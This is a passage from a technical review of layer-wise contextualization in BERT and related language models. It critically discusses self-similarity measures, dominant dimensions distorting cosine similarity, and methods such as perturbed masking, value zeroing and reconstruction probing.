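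Subtracting the baseline exaggerates the drop, however, because it limits even identical vectors to a score of 0.80 at the lower layer and 0.40 at the upper. The word's scores are 94% and 63% of those limits. The word is still more context-dependent at the upper layer, but the fall is about a third instead of two thirds.

In BERT, adjusted self-similarity falls on average towards the upper layers, and Ethayarajh concludes that these layers are more context-specific. The baseline similarity between random words generally rises with depth, but drops sharply from layer 11 to layer 12. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) also found that random words become more similar towards BERT's upper layers.

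The words with the lowest self-similarity include "the", "of" and "to", which have few senses but occur in very varied contexts. Ethayarajh infers that the variation in a word's vectors comes more from the variety of its contexts than from the number of its meanings. Falling self-similarity is therefore evidence of contextualization, but not necessarily of contextual meaning.

To test whether BERT assigns each word a small set of sense vectors, Ethayarajh also measured the share of the variation in a word's vectors that lies along a single direction. This share averages below 5% at every layer. If the vectors are equally long, the share can be lower than their average cosine only when the word's mean vector has first been removed, so the figure presumably describes variation around the mean. If "bank" had two fixed vectors, one per sense, all of that variation would lie along the line between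 them. The low figure is good evidence against fixed sense vectors, but it does not rule out a loose cluster of vectors for each sense.

In BERT, words in the same sentence generally become less similar to each other in the upper layers, although they remain more similar than random words. Context therefore does not simply make all the words in a sentence more alike.

### Short sentences and longer ones

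Vijayakumar and colleagues chose words with several senses and compared each word's vectors in two sentences that use different senses. Their first dataset has 29 words and 58 short sentences. The target word always comes second, after "The", so nearly all the context follows it. The second dataset has 114 words and 228 longer sentences from news and Wikipedia, where the target can appear anywhere.

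In BERT-base, the cosine between the vectors for a word's two occurrences, averaged over all layers and words, was 0.63 after self-attention, 0.73 inside the feed-forward step and 0.86 at the layer's output. These are raw cosines without a random-pair baseline, so the lower value after self-attention does not show that those vectors contain more information about sense.

In the short sentences, the two occurrences differed most in the upper layers at all three points, which fits Ethayarajh's result. In the longer sentences, the three points followed different patterns, and the feed-forward vectors were the least similar in the lower layers. Vijayakumar and colleagues conclude that the layer where BERT looks most contextual depends on the word's position and the length of its context, and does not generalize across kinds of sentence.

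The datasets differ in position, length and subject matter, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of position from that of length. One way to separate these effects would be to put the same neutral opening before only one sentence in each short pair. This would change the target's position in that sentence but not the words that determine its sense.

They also trained linear probes to identify the sense at each of the 36 points (three in each of the 12 layers). On the short sentences, accuracy was highest in the middle and upper layers. But they held out only about 12 sentences (20%) for testing, so each one changes the accuracy by roughly 8 percentage points.

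The probes did very poorly on the 228 longer sentences. That dataset contains only one sentence for each sense of a word, so a sense in the test set can appear in the training set only if several words share the same label. A probe could therefore fail even if BERT represented every sense perfectly.

On the full collection of 34,879 examples, accuracy was similar at every layer. Vijayakumar and colleagues suggest that the size of the dataset and the uneven frequency of its senses hid any differences. A probe that recognises the word and guesses its most common sense would also have similar accuracy at every layer. Zhao and colleagues' semantic-class probes, which had far more data, improved with depth, so the flat result is probably due more to the dataset than to BERT.

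### Same word or same meaning

Comparing a word with itself cannot show how much of the remaining similarity comes from the word's form and how much from its meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) separated the two in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* by also comparing different words. They measured the average similarity $M$ in four conditions, pairing the same word or different words with the same meaning or different meanings.

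| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | $M_{SL}$: "bank" (lender) and "bank" (lender) | $M_{PS}$: "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) |
| Different word | $M_{SYN}$: "bank" (lender) and "lender" | $M_{CL}$: "bank" and an unrelated word |

Their lexical contribution ratio is

$$R_{\mathrm{lex}} = \frac{M_{PS} - M_{SYN}}{M_{SL} - M_{CL}}$$

A positive ratio means that sharing a word makes two vectors more alike than sharing a meaning does. At a ratio of zero, word and meaning contribute equally, so the layer would still represent the word's form.

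To turn the ratio into shares, suppose that a shared word adds $a$ to the similarity of two vectors, that a shared meaning adds $b$, and that the two effects simply add up. Then $M_{PS} = M_{CL} + a$, $M_{SYN} = M_{CL} + b$ and $M_{SL} = M_{CL} + a + b$, which gives

$$R_{\mathrm{lex}} = \frac{a-b}{a+b}, \qquad \frac{a}{a+b} = \frac{1 + R_{\mathrm{lex}}}{2}$$

If the similarities were 0.60 for $M_{SL}$, 0.50 for $M_{PS}$, 0.30 for $M_{SYN}$ and 0.20 for $M_{CL}$, the ratio would be $0.20/0.40 = 0.5$. The word would account for 75% of the range and the meaning for 25%. Ait Hou and Hwa found a departure from simple addition of less than 0.04 in every model.

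They tested 407 nouns and verbs in SemCor, a collection of mostly 1960s American texts with hand-labelled senses. Of these, 251 had suitable synonyms. The vectors come from inside the feed-forward step, not from the layer's output. The table gives their ratios for three 12-layer models, with layers counted from 1. It also gives the word's share in BERT, calculated with the formula above.

| Layer | BERT | Share due to the word in BERT | ELECTRA | GPT-2 |
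|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .662 | 83% | .686 | .735 |
| 2 | .566 | 78% | .528 | .629 |
| 3 | .552 | 78% | .482 | .560 |
| 4 | .471 | 74% | .428 | .494 |
| 5 | .398 | 70% | .367 | .446 |
| 6 | .409 | 70% | .307 | .441 |
| 7 | .367 | 68% | .250 | .423 |
| 8 | .313 | 66% | .268 | .418 |
| 9 | .275 | 64% | .264 | .447 |
| 10 | .225 | 61% | .309 | .462 |
| 11 | .360 | 68% | .381 | .399 |
| 12 | .209 | 60% | .542 | .290 |

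BERT's ratio falls from .662 to .209 at layer 12, with a clear rise at layer 11. The paper's caption to these figures wrongly puts the minimum at layer 10 (layer 9 in the paper's count from zero), with a value of 0.23. That matches the table's .225 for layer 10, but the table's value for layer 12 is lower, and the paper's row of minimum values also gives .209.

The other two models end differently, probably because of how they were trained. ELECTRA reaches its minimum of .250 at layer 7 and then climbs to .542, while GPT-2 falls to .290 at the last layer. Meaning therefore does not necessarily contribute more in higher layers.

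The rise at BERT's layer 11 may not reflect a loss of information about sense. Ait Hou and Hwa also counted neurons whose average activation for a word's two senses differed by more than two standard deviations. In BERT, 0.88% of neurons passed this test at layer 11, compared with 0.60% to 0.79% at other layers. But some words have only five sentences per sense, and with so few, slightly over 1% of neurons with normally distributed activations would pass by chance. These small differences between layers are therefore weak evidence.

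BERT's ratio is .778 for the input embeddings, before any context enters, so the fall appears to begin in the first block. Most of the fall happens by layer 10. It is more gradual than the early gains that Kunz and Kuhlmann found for unusual parts of speech, but the measures differ, since a probe can succeed using a few numbers in a vector, while this ratio depends on how similar the vectors are as a whole.

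Part of the contribution attributed to meaning probably comes from topic. Two sentences about lenders are likely to share words such as "loan" and "account", which can make their vectors for "bank" more alike even if BERT does not distinguish the word's senses.

The size of the ratio also depends on the text. Ait Hou and Hwa repeated the test with 20 nouns in Wikipedia sentences, and GPT-2's ratio fell from 0.98 to 0.57. On SemCor it fell from about 0.74 to 0.29, so the two results match only in direction, although Ait Hou and Hwa describe them as closely matching. In BERT, a shared word again mattered more than a shared meaning at every layer.

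### What else moves the vectors

Changing a word's spelling can move its vector considerably. Matthews, Starr and van Schijndel (2024), in *Semantics or spelling?*, replaced one random letter in each of 68,725 words and compared the vectors before and after. Each edited word stayed in its original 100-word passage, so a reader could usually have guessed the intended word.

The damage depended on how the model splits words. BERT divides "contenders" into "contender" and "s" but splits the misspelling "contelders" into "con", "tel" and "ders". Words that were originally a single piece changed most. Their vectors before and after the edit had an average Spearman correlation of only about 0.5 across the models, even with the full passage as context. Context helped BERT noticeably but had almost no effect on RoBERTa.

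Matthews and colleagues conclude that changing one character destroys 40% to 60% of a word's "semantic identity". The correlation cannot establish that, because the numbers that change may represent spelling rather than meaning. A random letter can also turn one real word into another, such as "bank" into "tank". The experiment does show that a difference in word pieces alone can produce a large distance between two vectors. It covers only the final layer, so it cannot show which layer is most sensitive to such changes.

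Position is another source of difference. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2021), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, found that dimension 557 of BERT-base's 768 has the smallest value in 96.6% of all word vectors above the input layer. The same dimension has an extreme value in the position vector for the first place in the input, which a special marker always occupies. Luo and colleagues suggest that layer normalization, a rescaling step with learned weights, spreads the extreme value to every word, and that residual connections then carry it to higher layers.

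They also trained a probe to read each word's position from its vector. It was almost perfect at the three lowest layers and less accurate at higher ones. In Vijayakumar and colleagues' longer sentences, the target's position varied and its feed-forward vectors diverged most in the lower layers, so some of that divergence may reflect position instead of sense.

To test whether position causes the extreme values, Luo and colleagues trained two RoBERTa models from scratch, one with position vectors and one without. Only the model with position vectors produced extreme values. The model without them was far worse at predicting words, with a perplexity of 354.0 compared with 4.3 (lower is better). The result supports their explanation, but the extreme values might also be absent because this model learned so little.

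Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how far such dimensions affect cosine similarity. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so it is possible to calculate what each contributes:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert}$$

For example, the vectors $(10, 1, -1, 1)$ and $(10, -1, 1, -1)$ have a cosine of $97/103 \approx 0.94$. Without the first number in each, they point in opposite directions and have a cosine of $-1$.

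The table gives Timkey and van Schijndel's results for BERT, based on 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The third column shows how much of the average cosine comes from the dimension that contributes most. The fourth shows how well the cosines without that dimension predict the original ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The last column shows the same measure for Euclidean (straight-line) distance, leaving out the dimension with the highest variance.

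| Layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from one dimension | Cosine predicted without it | Distance predicted without one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .066 | 16% | .999 | .997 |
| 1 | .154 | 54% | .894 | .994 |
| 2 | .224 | 79% | .580 | .993 |
| 4 | .283 | 78% | .459 | .988 |
| 6 | .382 | 79% | .343 | .988 |
| 8 | .326 | 67% | .400 | .969 |
| 10 | .396 | 82% | .119 | .762 |
| 11 | .506 | 88% | .046 | .434 |
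| 12 | .370 | 69% | .213 | .990 |

At layer 11, one dimension accounts for 88% of the average cosine, and the other 767 together contribute only about 0.06. Removing that dimension also almost completely changes which pairs look similar. Raw cosines are therefore least reliable in the upper layers, where researchers have most often looked for meaning. Euclidean distance is much more reliable in BERT, except at layers 10 and 11.

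These figures come from random tokens, including full stops. In all the models, the dominant dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position, so two occurrences of "bank" may differ less in such a dimension than "bank" and a full stop do.

### What the corrections change

Subtracting a random-pair baseline does not fully remove the effect of a dominant dimension. Suppose that a dimension has the same value in every vector and makes up a share $p$ of each vector's squared length. If $c$ is the cosine calculated from all the other dimensions, the full cosine is $p + (1-p)c$. Subtracting the baseline removes the first term but leaves the factor $1-p$:

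$$\mathrm{SelfSim}^* = (1-p)\left(c_{\text{same word}} - c_{\text{random}}\right)$$

In BERT, the largest dimension contributes about 0.08 to the average cosine at layer 1 and about 0.45 at layer 11. If those were the values of $p$, and the difference in brackets were 0.6 at both layers, adjusted self-similarity would fall by 40%, from 0.55 to 0.33, with no change in how the other dimensions respond to context. Real dominant dimensions vary somewhat, so this is only a rough estimate of the distortion.

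Experiments that removed the dominant dimensions support the same conclusion. When Luo and colleagues set dimension 557 to zero, which they call clipping, BERT's vectors became close to isotropic and adjusted self-similarity rose, but it still fell with depth, as Ethayarajh had found. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five largest contributors from each layer and found high self-similarity throughout the network. The uncorrected figures therefore overstate how much context changes a word's vector in the upper layers.

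Clipping can also change which layer appears to encode word sense best. Luo and colleagues used 5,428 pairs from the Word-in-Context dataset, in which one word appears in two sentences and the task is to decide whether it has the same sense in both. They answered "same" whenever the cosine similarity between the word's two vectors was above a threshold. Clipping moved BERT's best layer from 7 (67.5% correct) to 10 (68.4%), and RoBERTa's from 10 to 11.

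The gain in accuracy is small, and the layer and threshold were chosen on the same pairs used for scoring. Still, removing one of the 768 numbers in each vector moved BERT-base's best layer from the middle of the stack to the upper third, though BERT-large's best layer remained layer 12 of 24. The choice of a single best layer is thus as fragile in these comparisons as in probing studies.

Luo and colleagues clipped dimensions by hand only as a demonstration. For general use, they recommend whitening, which transforms the vectors so that all dimensions have the same variance and none are correlated. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardization, which rescales each dimension and also protects Alleman and colleagues' shuffling results from the problem. Matthews and colleagues used Spearman correlation, which replaces the numbers in each vector with their ranks, so an extreme value counts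 only as the highest or lowest rank.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested these corrections against human ratings of how similar two words are. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences, calculated the cosine for each pair of words, and correlated the results with the ratings. After standardization, the later layers of the models correlated with the ratings at least as strongly as the middle layers did. Standardization improved the correlation at all but the early layers of BERT. This weakens earlier evidence that the last layers lose information about word meaning, such as Ethayarajh's finding that static vectors from BERT's lower layers matched human ratings better than those from its upper layers. But averaging over hundreds of sentences removes most of what is specific to any one of them, so the test measures a word's general meaning rather than its meaning in context.

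Removing a dimension that dominates cosine similarity can improve a measure of similarity but discard information that BERT uses. Timkey and van Schijndel set one dimension at a time to zero and measured the change in the models' predictions. In GPT-2 and XLNet, the dominant dimensions had almost no effect on predictions at the last layer. The mismatch between a dimension's influence on similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT.

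### Checking that the difference follows the sense

Human judgements provide stronger evidence than self-similarity, because differences due only to position or word pieces should not predict how people judge a word's meaning. In *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words*, Riviere, Beatty-Martínez and Trott wrote pairs of nearly identical Spanish sentences that use an ambiguous noun in the same sense or in different senses. They asked people to rate how related the two uses were and compared the ratings with the vectors of several BERT-based models. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) applied the same approach to every layer of a range of models, measuring how much of the variation in human ratings is explained by the cosine distance between the word's two vectors. No model exceeded the agreement between human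 raters, even at its best layer.

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared the two senses of words such as "bank" in three left-to-right models. In Llama-3.2-3B, the median cosine distance between the senses was 0.48 in the early layers, 0.55 in the middle and 0.48 in the late layers. To test whether word order alone could explain these distances, they also compared words such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". Those distances were only 0.11, 0.22 and 0.19.

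Moving a word and changing its grammatical role therefore does not explain the larger distances. But the control sentences contain the same words in a different order, while the two sentences for "bank" share almost no words. The larger distances may therefore partly reflect the change of topic. A closer control would use two sentences that differ just as much but use "bank" in the same sense.

Scott and colleagues also found that the distance between a word's two senses can be a poor guide to how a model uses the word. In all three models, the senses moved partly back together in the late layers, while the predictions of the next word kept diverging. This may not apply to masked language models. *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared BERT with several left-to-right models and found that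 the layer that best separated the senses varied between model families.

A toolkit from August 2026 makes it possible to run such comparisons on many models in the same way. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, use what they call bridge forms, which are words that occur in several subjects with a different sense in each. For example, the toolkit collects "current" from Wikipedia articles on electricity, finance and physical geography. For each occurrence $i$ and each pair of subjects, it calculates the silhouette score at every layer:

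$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max(a(i), b(i))}$$

Here $a(i)$ is the average cosine distance from occurrence $i$ to other occurrences from the same subject, and $b(i)$ is the average distance to those from the other subject. If $a(i)$ is 0.2 and $b(i)$ is 0.5, the score is 0.6. A score near zero means the two subjects are not separated, as the toolkit's designers expect at layer 0.

Unlike self-similarity, the score is unaffected by a constant dominant dimension, because such a dimension multiplies both distances by the same factor, $1-p$, which cancels out of the ratio. The factor also cancels out of $R_{\mathrm{lex}}$, which divides one difference between cosines by another. A dominant dimension that varies between occurrences can still distort both measures.

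The manual reports no findings about BERT or any other model, and the toolkit has no built-in significance test. The toolkit's greater weakness for this question is that it uses an article's subject as a stand-in for a word's sense. Articles on electricity and finance differ in nearly all their vocabulary, so the vectors for any word might separate by subject. Running the toolkit on a word that means the same in both, such as "increase", would show how much separation comes from the subject alone.

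## Masking, replacing or silencing one context word at a time

Two sentences about different kinds of bank usually differ in most of their words, so comparing them cannot show which neighbouring word changed the vector for "bank". Three methods measure the effect of a single neighbour. The table shows how each would measure what "account" contributes to the vector for "bank" in "I accessed the bank account".

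| Method | What the experimenter does | What the experimenter measures |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed masking | Hides "bank", then hides "account" as well | The change in BERT's final vector or prediction for "bank" |
| Value zeroing | Stops "account" from contributing to "bank" inside one layer | The change in that layer's output for "bank" |
| Reconstruction probing | Hides every word but "account", and gives "account" the vectors it had in the full sentence | How probable "bank" becomes as a prediction |

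Only value zeroing gives a separate score for each layer.

### Perturbed masking

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, wanted to find out what BERT has learned about grammar without training a probe, since a probe might learn the grammar itself. They run BERT once with a mask marker in place of "bank", and once with markers in place of both "bank" and "account". Each time they take the final vector at the position of "bank". The impact of a context word $x_j$ on a target word $x_i$ is the distance between the two vectors:

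$$f(x_i, x_j) = d\left(H(\mathbf{x} \setminus \{x_i\})_i,\; H(\mathbf{x} \setminus \{x_i, x_j\})_i\right)$$

Here $H(\cdot)_i$ is the vector at position $i$, and the braces contain the masked words. Wu and colleagues tried two versions of $d$. One is the Euclidean distance between the vectors, and the other is the fall in the probability BERT gives the original word. If BERT gave "bank" a probability of 0.30 when "account" was visible and 0.02 when it was masked, the impact would be 0.28.

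Repeating this for every pair of words gives a matrix of impacts. A five-word sentence takes 15 runs, five with one word masked and ten with two. The matrix can be asymmetric, because "account" may help predict "bank" more than the reverse.

One of their example sentences contains the words "social media transitions on Capitol Hill". "Media" and "on" are both next to "transitions", but "media", which belongs to the same phrase, had a much greater impact on it. To test this more widely, Wu and colleagues built a dependency tree for each sentence from its impact matrix. The table shows the percentage of words that each method attached to the correct parent. WSJ10 contains short newspaper sentences, and PUD is a set of 1,000 longer ones.

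| Method | WSJ10 | PUD |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, distance between vectors | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| BERT, fall in probability | 52.7 | 34.1 |
| Attaching every word to the next one | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| BERT with random weights, distance between vectors | 16.9 | 10.2 |

The distances clearly reflect something BERT learned in training, but they beat the simple rule of attaching each word to the next by only 6.7 points on PUD, or 12.2 points if the direction of each link is ignored. Some of the errors are differences in convention. In "It closed on Sunday", the head of "on Sunday" is "on" according to the impacts but "Sunday" in the reference tree.

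Masking one neighbour at a time can miss a word's influence when another word gives the same clue. "Accessed" and "account" both suggest a financial bank, so masking either one may change little while the other is still visible. Acs and colleagues used Shapley values because of this weakness.

### How much of the sentence a prediction uses

Lai, Lalwani and Zhang (2020), in *Context Analysis for Pre-trained Masked Language Models*, reduce this problem by masking words cumulatively. They hide the target, then repeatedly mask whichever context word makes the least difference to the target's probability. They stop when the target's negative log-likelihood has risen by 0.2, at which point its probability is about 82% of its starting value. They count the words still visible as the ones the model used.

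They also ran the procedure in the opposite order, masking the most important words first until BERT predicted the target no better than with the whole sentence masked. They call these masked words essential. In a sentence about the most comfortable fabric to wear in hot weather, they say "fabric" would be almost impossible to guess without "cotton" and "wear". In a third test, they hid all the context and revealed it gradually from the target outwards.

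One study compared BERT with a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. The two models had a similar number of parameters and were trained from scratch on the same text. The study then tested them on about 12,900 English sentences.

| Share of the context | BERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Used | 75% | 30% |
| Window needed around the target | 78% | 50% |
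| Essential | 35% | 20% |

The sentences average about 20 words, so BERT uses roughly 14 context words, about 7 of which are essential. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the useful context for semantic classes extends about five words on each side. The two results are compatible, because predicting the exact word takes more information than deciding whether it names a person or a food. The threshold of 0.2 also includes words with only a slight influence.

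The essential words were on average 6.3 positions from the target, compared with 9.4 for all context words, and were closer in the dependency tree. Nouns, verbs and adjectives needed more context than prepositions and determiners.

Lai and colleagues made BERT ignore the most distant 22% of words while fine-tuning it to recognise named entities. The F1 score on the test set fell only from 90.8 to 90.6. Limiting attention to five words on each side reduced it to 90.3. But information from more distant words could still reach a given word by moving a few words at each layer, as in Zhao and colleagues' tagging experiment.

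These tests show how much context affects BERT's prediction but not which layers encode that context. Lai and colleagues chose not to use the internal vectors because some newer networks have connections that skip between layers and may not have clearly defined layers.

### Value zeroing

Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, measure the contribution of a context word inside one layer. Value zeroing sets the value of "account" to zero in every attention head while the layer computes its new vector for "bank". Without word $j$, the weighted sum of values for word $i$ in one head is

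$$z_i^{\neg j} = \sum_{k \neq j} a_{ik}\, v_k$$

where $a_{ik}$ is the attention weight from word $i$ to word $k$. The rest of the layer then runs as usual, including the residual connections and the feed-forward step. If the layer's normal output for "bank" is $\tilde x_i$ and its output without "account" is $\tilde x_i^{\neg j}$, the score is the cosine distance between them:

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\left(\tilde x_i, \tilde x_i^{\neg j}\right)$$

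Suppose a simplified layer has one attention head, two-dimensional vectors and no feed-forward step. "Bank" enters as (2, 0), and attention adds (0, 2) from "account" and (1, 0) from the other words. The output is (3, 2) normally and (3, 0) without "account". The cosine between these is 0.83, so the score for "account" is 0.17.

Silencing "account" leaves the attention weights unchanged, so no other word makes up for the missing contribution. Masking "account" in the input changes the queries and keys as well as the values, which also changes how much "bank" attends to every other word. Mohebbi and colleagues argue that removing words from the input is therefore an unreliable way to study how a layer mixes context.

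The experiment used 4,276 sentences from BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. Half were used for fine-tuning, and the scores were tested on the other 2,138. In each sentence, a single cue word determines the correct form of a target word. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the target is "do" and the cue is "pictures". The target was masked, each remaining word was scored at every layer, and the cue's share of the total score was measured. BERT-base chose the correct form in 96% of cases, and in 99% after fine-tuning.

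Value zeroing gave the cue a larger share at every layer than other measures of context mixing did. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores. The results for RoBERTa and ELECTRA were similar. But this does not prove that value zeroing is more accurate at each layer, because BERT might not use the cue at every layer. It must use the cue at some layer, since nothing else in the sentence determines the answer.

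They also trained probes to tell from the masked word's vector whether the missing form was singular or plural. They scored the probes by compression, which is the number of bits needed to record the labels by guessing divided by the number needed with the probe's help. A score of 1 means the vectors do not help, and a score of 2 means they halve the number of bits. In the fine-tuned model, compression jumped from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9, and the cue's share of the value-zeroing score was also higher at these layers.

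Layer 4, in the lower third of the network, and layer 9, in the upper third, add about the same amount of information. The number of bits needed per label falls from 0.66 to 0.58 at layer 4 and from 0.49 to 0.41 at layer 9. The jump at layer 9 looks about twice as large because the scale exaggerates it.

Across the layers, the cue's share had a rank correlation of 0.65 with compression in the original model and 0.64 in the fine-tuned one. This is fairly weak support, because compression rises steadily with depth, so any score that tends to rise with depth would correlate with it, whether or not it measured context mixing.

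Mohebbi and colleagues also combined the value zeroing scores from all layers and compared them with how much BERT's preference for the correct form fell when they blanked out each word. The rank correlation was 0.26, or 0.31 after fine-tuning. This was higher than for any other method they tried, but it leaves most of the variation in BERT's behaviour unexplained.

Mohebbi and colleagues' scores depend little on the choice of distance, showing the same pattern with Euclidean distance, Spearman correlation and normalised vectors. A few dominant dimensions can badly distort cosines between different words, but they suggest that their scores are less affected because they compare each vector only with an altered version of itself. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) later applied value zeroing to left-to-right models as well, measuring its effect at the step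 where the model generates the target.

### Accumulated and single-layer effects

A change to the input affects every layer, so its effect on "bank" can build up through the stack. Ignoring normalization, each layer adds an update $G_l$ to the vector it receives. Let $H_{l-1}$ be the vectors of all the words entering layer $l$ in the original sentence, and $H'_{l-1}$ the vectors after the experimenter replaces "account". Since "bank" itself stays the same, the total change in its vector at layer $l$ is

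$$\delta_l = \sum_{k=1}^{l} \left[ G_k(H'_{k-1}) - G_k(H_{k-1}) \right]$$

where $G_k$ is the update for "bank". The total at layer 12 contains the differences from all 12 layers. From layer 2 on, those differences also include indirect effects. Replacing "account" changes the vectors for "accessed" and "the" at layer 1, and "bank" then attends to those altered vectors at layer 2.

Value zeroing leaves a layer's inputs unchanged and removes one word's contribution inside the layer, so it can give the opposite profile to replacing that word in the input of the same network. Suppose "account" pushes the vector for "bank" in the same direction at four successive layers, by 4, 3, 2 and 1 units. The influence measured by value zeroing would shrink with depth, while the total effect measured by replacing "account" would grow from 4 to 7, 9 and 10. The two measurements are related much like a probe's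 increments and its level, although value zeroing leaves out indirect effects.

In the upper layers, value zeroing does not isolate the influence of a single context word. By layer 9, the vector for "account" also contains information from "accessed" and from "bank" itself, and zeroing its value removes that information too. Information that passed from "account" to "bank" at layer 2 remains, because the residual connections carry it upwards. A low score at layer 9 therefore does not mean that "account" has stopped affecting the representation of "bank".

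The same distinction explains a dispute over how much BERT mixes context at all. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, compared the part of a word's new vector that comes from other words with the part that comes from the word's own position:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \tilde x_{i \leftarrow \text{context}} \rVert}{\lVert \tilde x_{i \leftarrow \text{context}} \rVert + \lVert \tilde x_{i \leftarrow i} \rVert}$$

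The ratio was considerably below 0.5 in masked language models, which suggests that the attention step mostly preserves its input. Mohebbi and colleagues object that above the first layer, the preserved vector already contains context. Small amounts of mixing in each layer can produce a heavily contextualized word vector. In a simple mixture where each layer kept 80% of the incoming vector and took 20% from context, only $0.8^{12}$, or about 7%, of the original embedding would remain at layer 12.

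Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, measured the accumulated effect of very small changes to the input. They replaced one token $t_i$ with its nearest neighbour in BERT's vocabulary $V$:

$$t'_i = \underset{t \in V \setminus \{t_i\}}{\mathrm{argmax}}\; \cos\left(E(t_i), E(t)\right)$$

where $E$ gives a token's context-free embedding. They used 500 film reviews and a 12-layer BERT that had been fine-tuned to classify reviews as positive or negative. In each review, they chose the five tokens whose replacement moved the input embeddings least, and measured the Euclidean distance between the original and altered reviews at every layer. The average distance grew with depth, except at the last layer, where it fell. Conti and colleagues attribute the fall to fine-tuning, which adapts the last layer to the classification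 task.

The growth is consistent with effects accumulating, but the design makes some growth likely in any case. Conti and colleagues chose the replacements that caused the smallest shift at layer 0, which guarantees an unusually low starting point. The distances also cover the whole review, including the replaced token, so they do not show how much the neighbouring tokens changed. Alleman and colleagues rescaled the vectors at each layer when they shuffled blocks of words, but Conti and colleagues did not, so part of the trend may reflect differences in the length or spread of the vectors.

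Most of the replaced tokens were punctuation marks and numbers, which limits what the experiment can show about meaning. Nearest neighbours also do not always preserve meaning. The closest token to "ashamed" is "embarrassed", but the next closest is "proud".

Conti and colleagues also tracked the vector for the word "ashamed" in one review across the layers. The word's own embedding was the closest to this vector up to layer 9 and the second closest at layer 10, but was not among the five closest at layers 11 and 12. They conclude that the early layers are better proxies for the input. That seems reasonable for this fine-tuned model, which no longer has to predict words, but it may not hold for the top layers of BERT before fine-tuning.

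To test individual layers, Scott and colleagues took the vector from one context, inserted it at a single layer while the model processed another context, and let the remaining layers run. In their left-to-right models, swaps in the early layers had little effect on the output, and swaps in the late layers almost completely determined it. In Llama-3.2-3B, the predictions after a late swap shared more than 95% of their tokens with those from the context that supplied the vector. A late vector carries everything that earlier layers have added, and fewer layers remain that could overwrite it, so this result does not mean that the late layers add most of the contextual information.

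Ghosh, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation*, compared "Enjoying a beautiful day at the park!" with "Enjoying a beautiful walk at the beach!" and calculated how far each word's vector moved at layer 8 of BERT-base. They describe layer 8 as a "semantic consolidation zone", but they chose it in advance because earlier probing studies had located meaning around that layer. Comparing one pair of sentences at one layer is not evidence for that choice and cannot show where context has the most effect.

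### What one word's vector reveals about another

Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, tested what the vector for one word encodes about the words around it. They generated five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge" and trained a classifier on the vectors at a single position. In one task, the classifier had to tell from the vector for "questioned" whether the subject was singular or plural. Each task had 4,000 training and 1,000 test sentences.

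They chose the words so that only the target word's context-free vector gave any clue to the answer. For instance, all the verbs in the number task are in the past tense, because "questioned" has the same form after "lawyer" and "lawyers". A classifier that succeeds on another word's vector must therefore be using information that the model has moved between positions.

BERT's vectors revealed the number and animacy of both nouns well at every position. The subject's own vector revealed its gender almost perfectly, but the vectors of other words did so only about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The pattern was similar when Klafka and Ettinger added words between the original ones, as in "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge".

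They also trained a classifier to pick the neighbouring word out of 30 candidates. It did far better than chance but well below 100%, and they conclude that BERT encodes a neighbour's general features more strongly than its identity. The accuracies do not quite establish this, because telling singular from plural takes one bit of information, while choosing among 30 equally common words takes about 4.9. A vector could therefore contain more information about a word's identity than about its number and still give lower accuracy on the identity task.

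Klafka and Ettinger used BERT's final layer and found the same overall patterns in layer 11, the second-to-last. Their results show that BERT has spread information about a word across the sentence by layer 11, but not in which layers this happens.

In *Reconstruction Probing*, Kim, Khilnani and colleagues (2023) use BERT's own predictions instead of training a classifier. They first run the full sentence, "I accessed the bank account", and store the vectors for "account" at every layer. Then they mask all the other words and run the model again, replacing the vectors for "account" with the stored ones at each layer. The prediction for "bank" can then depend only on "account" and on any information from the original sentence in its stored vectors.

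They compare the resulting probability $p$ with a baseline $q$, for which they mask every word and also remove the position vectors. The score is the log odds ratio:

$$\mathrm{LOR}(p, q) = \ln\left(\frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}\right)$$

If the probability of "bank" were 0.001 in the baseline and 0.2 with the stored vectors for "account", the score would be about 5.5. A score of 0 would mean "account" made no difference. The score does not show which layer supplied the information, because Kim and colleagues insert the vectors at all layers at once and measure the prediction at the end.

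They applied the method to BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, using 10,000 sentences from written English. The original word was among BERT's ten most likely predictions in 22.1% of cases, compared with 8.2% for DistilBERT and 7.9% for RoBERTa. Words directly linked in the dependency tree helped to predict each other more than unrelated words did, and the benefit fell most sharply between distances of one and two words.

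Kim and colleagues expected function words such as "the" and "of" to encode more about the content words they belong to than those content words encode about them, because function words carry little information of their own but have vectors just as large. This held for BERT, but RoBERTa showed no consistent difference and DistilBERT mostly showed the opposite.

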